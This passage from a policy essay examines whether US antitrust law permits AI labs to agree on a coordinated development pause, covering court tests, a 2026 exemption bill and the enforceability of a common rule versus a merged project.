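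A court would then have to choose a test. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn them without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause could count as one because the labs would be promising not to develop or release products.

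The rule of reason allows a lot of cooperation, such as joint research or common testing standards, but it may not allow labs to agree to a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs defending a pause would make a similar argument, that competition makes them build AI too fast. They could reply that AI threatens far more people than a badly built bridge, but no court has ruled on whether that matters.

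The legal risk also depends on the details of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models. The risk is highest if the labs promise this to one another and lower if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though one lab's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. The terms that would make a pause work, such as notice to other labs, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement.

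A lab that expected to win in court might still refuse to sign. It could face years of litigation, class actions, triple damages, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that companies would have to consider their duties to shareholders.

Some evidence suggests that antitrust fears already limit cooperation. Most of the leading labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese labs, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and calls antitrust a central obstacle, though it adds that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. The American labs share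 an interest in acting together against distillation, so their caution there is fairly good evidence that the legal fear is real and not just an excuse for not cooperating.

### Guidance and exemptions

In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave competitors some reassurance about collaborating by issuing guidelines that explained how they would judge collaborations and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

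In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked them to cover AI safety. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright, but the guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. A lab can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but the review often takes months.

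Congress could give labs more room to cooperate under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages participants can face. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger. He also offers as a model a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

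A bipartisan bill follows the 2015 model and goes further. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. According to a Just Security article by people who advised the sponsors, the bill would protect labs that address certain risks by coordinating delays in developing or releasing AI. These risks include AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, humans losing substantial ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI improving itself in ways that create such dangers.

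The labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If somebody sued, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. These conditions make it harder to use the bill as cover for a cartel, but they may also make a lab's lawyers nervous, because a delay that makes AI safer can also make money for the labs that agree to it.

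Opponents think the labs don't need an exemption or shouldn't have one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The American Conservative warns that pacing would help established labs at the expense of newcomers. Thayer argues that the Accord should settle the matter, but the Accord's promises concern controls and audits and don't give the labs a lawful way to agree on speed. The debate was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to discuss whether existing law could already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

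The worry about a cartel is reasonable. A few companies that agree to slow research could spend less on it while newcomers struggled to meet the standards they had set. Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless, but he thinks the law should distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or current output, since a lab that does less research has more compute for its customers.

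A more basic weakness is that an exemption would let labs agree to slow down but give them no reason to keep the agreement. In Gan's model, each lab would gain by speeding up again as soon as the others had slowed. A law that ordered every lab to slow down could punish cheating, and Felstead notes that it would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Congress would have to act in either case, so it might as well pass such a law if it can agree on one.

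### A common rule compared with a merger

A common rule would be harder to enforce among separate labs than within a merged one. If all the labs obeyed, they would stay level, so any lab could improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up. Inspectors would have to know how several companies were using their chips. Counting the chips is fairly easy, but a lab can use the same model to answer customers' questions and to do its own research, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two uses apart. Evaluators embedded in the labs could look at training records and talk to staff, and rival labs would have good reason to report suspected cheating.

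A merger would remove this kind of cheating between companies, but, like a common rule, it would still require controlling developers outside the project. Fewer outsiders would be able to expose the project if it broke its own limits. An inspector who found a violation would also be asking the government to stop its only frontier program, rather than asking for one of several labs to stop.

A rule is easier to undo than a merger. Congress could loosen or repeal it, and the labs would still have their staff, models and customers. To reverse a merger, the government would have to divide all of these among new owners, against the wishes of officials who had come to depend on the project. Anyone unsure whether slowing down is necessary should therefore prefer to try a rule first. But companies could lobby to weaken a rule from the day it passed, and a president who opposed it could enforce it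 half-heartedly. Anthropic gave up its obligation to pause partly because it doubted that its competitors would be as careful, and a government could abandon a rule because it had the same doubt about China.

Neither a merger nor a domestic rule would bind Chinese developers. In Gan's two-country example, the follower would overtake the Americans in about 14 months under either arrangement if the Americans slowed to the pace set by the best domestic rule. A merged project might keep its lead a little longer because it could pool its chips and guard its methods better. Separate labs under a civilian rule would look less like a weapons program, which could make Beijing less inclined to hurry.

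Amodei proposes slowing the Americans and the Chinese together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against theft and distillation. These measures could make China take longer to catch up, which would allow the Americans to delay longer. They also help explain why the Global Times saw his proposal as containment. An American rule that came with new export controls might provoke some of the same reaction as a merger.

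Congress could write a rule that lapsed if Chinese developers came too close to American ones. That condition would make the rule easier to pass and limit the damage if China raced ahead. But it would also give any lab that wanted to escape the rule a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, as Soviet designers exaggerated American progress to win contracts. Someone other than the labs would therefore have to measure the gap.
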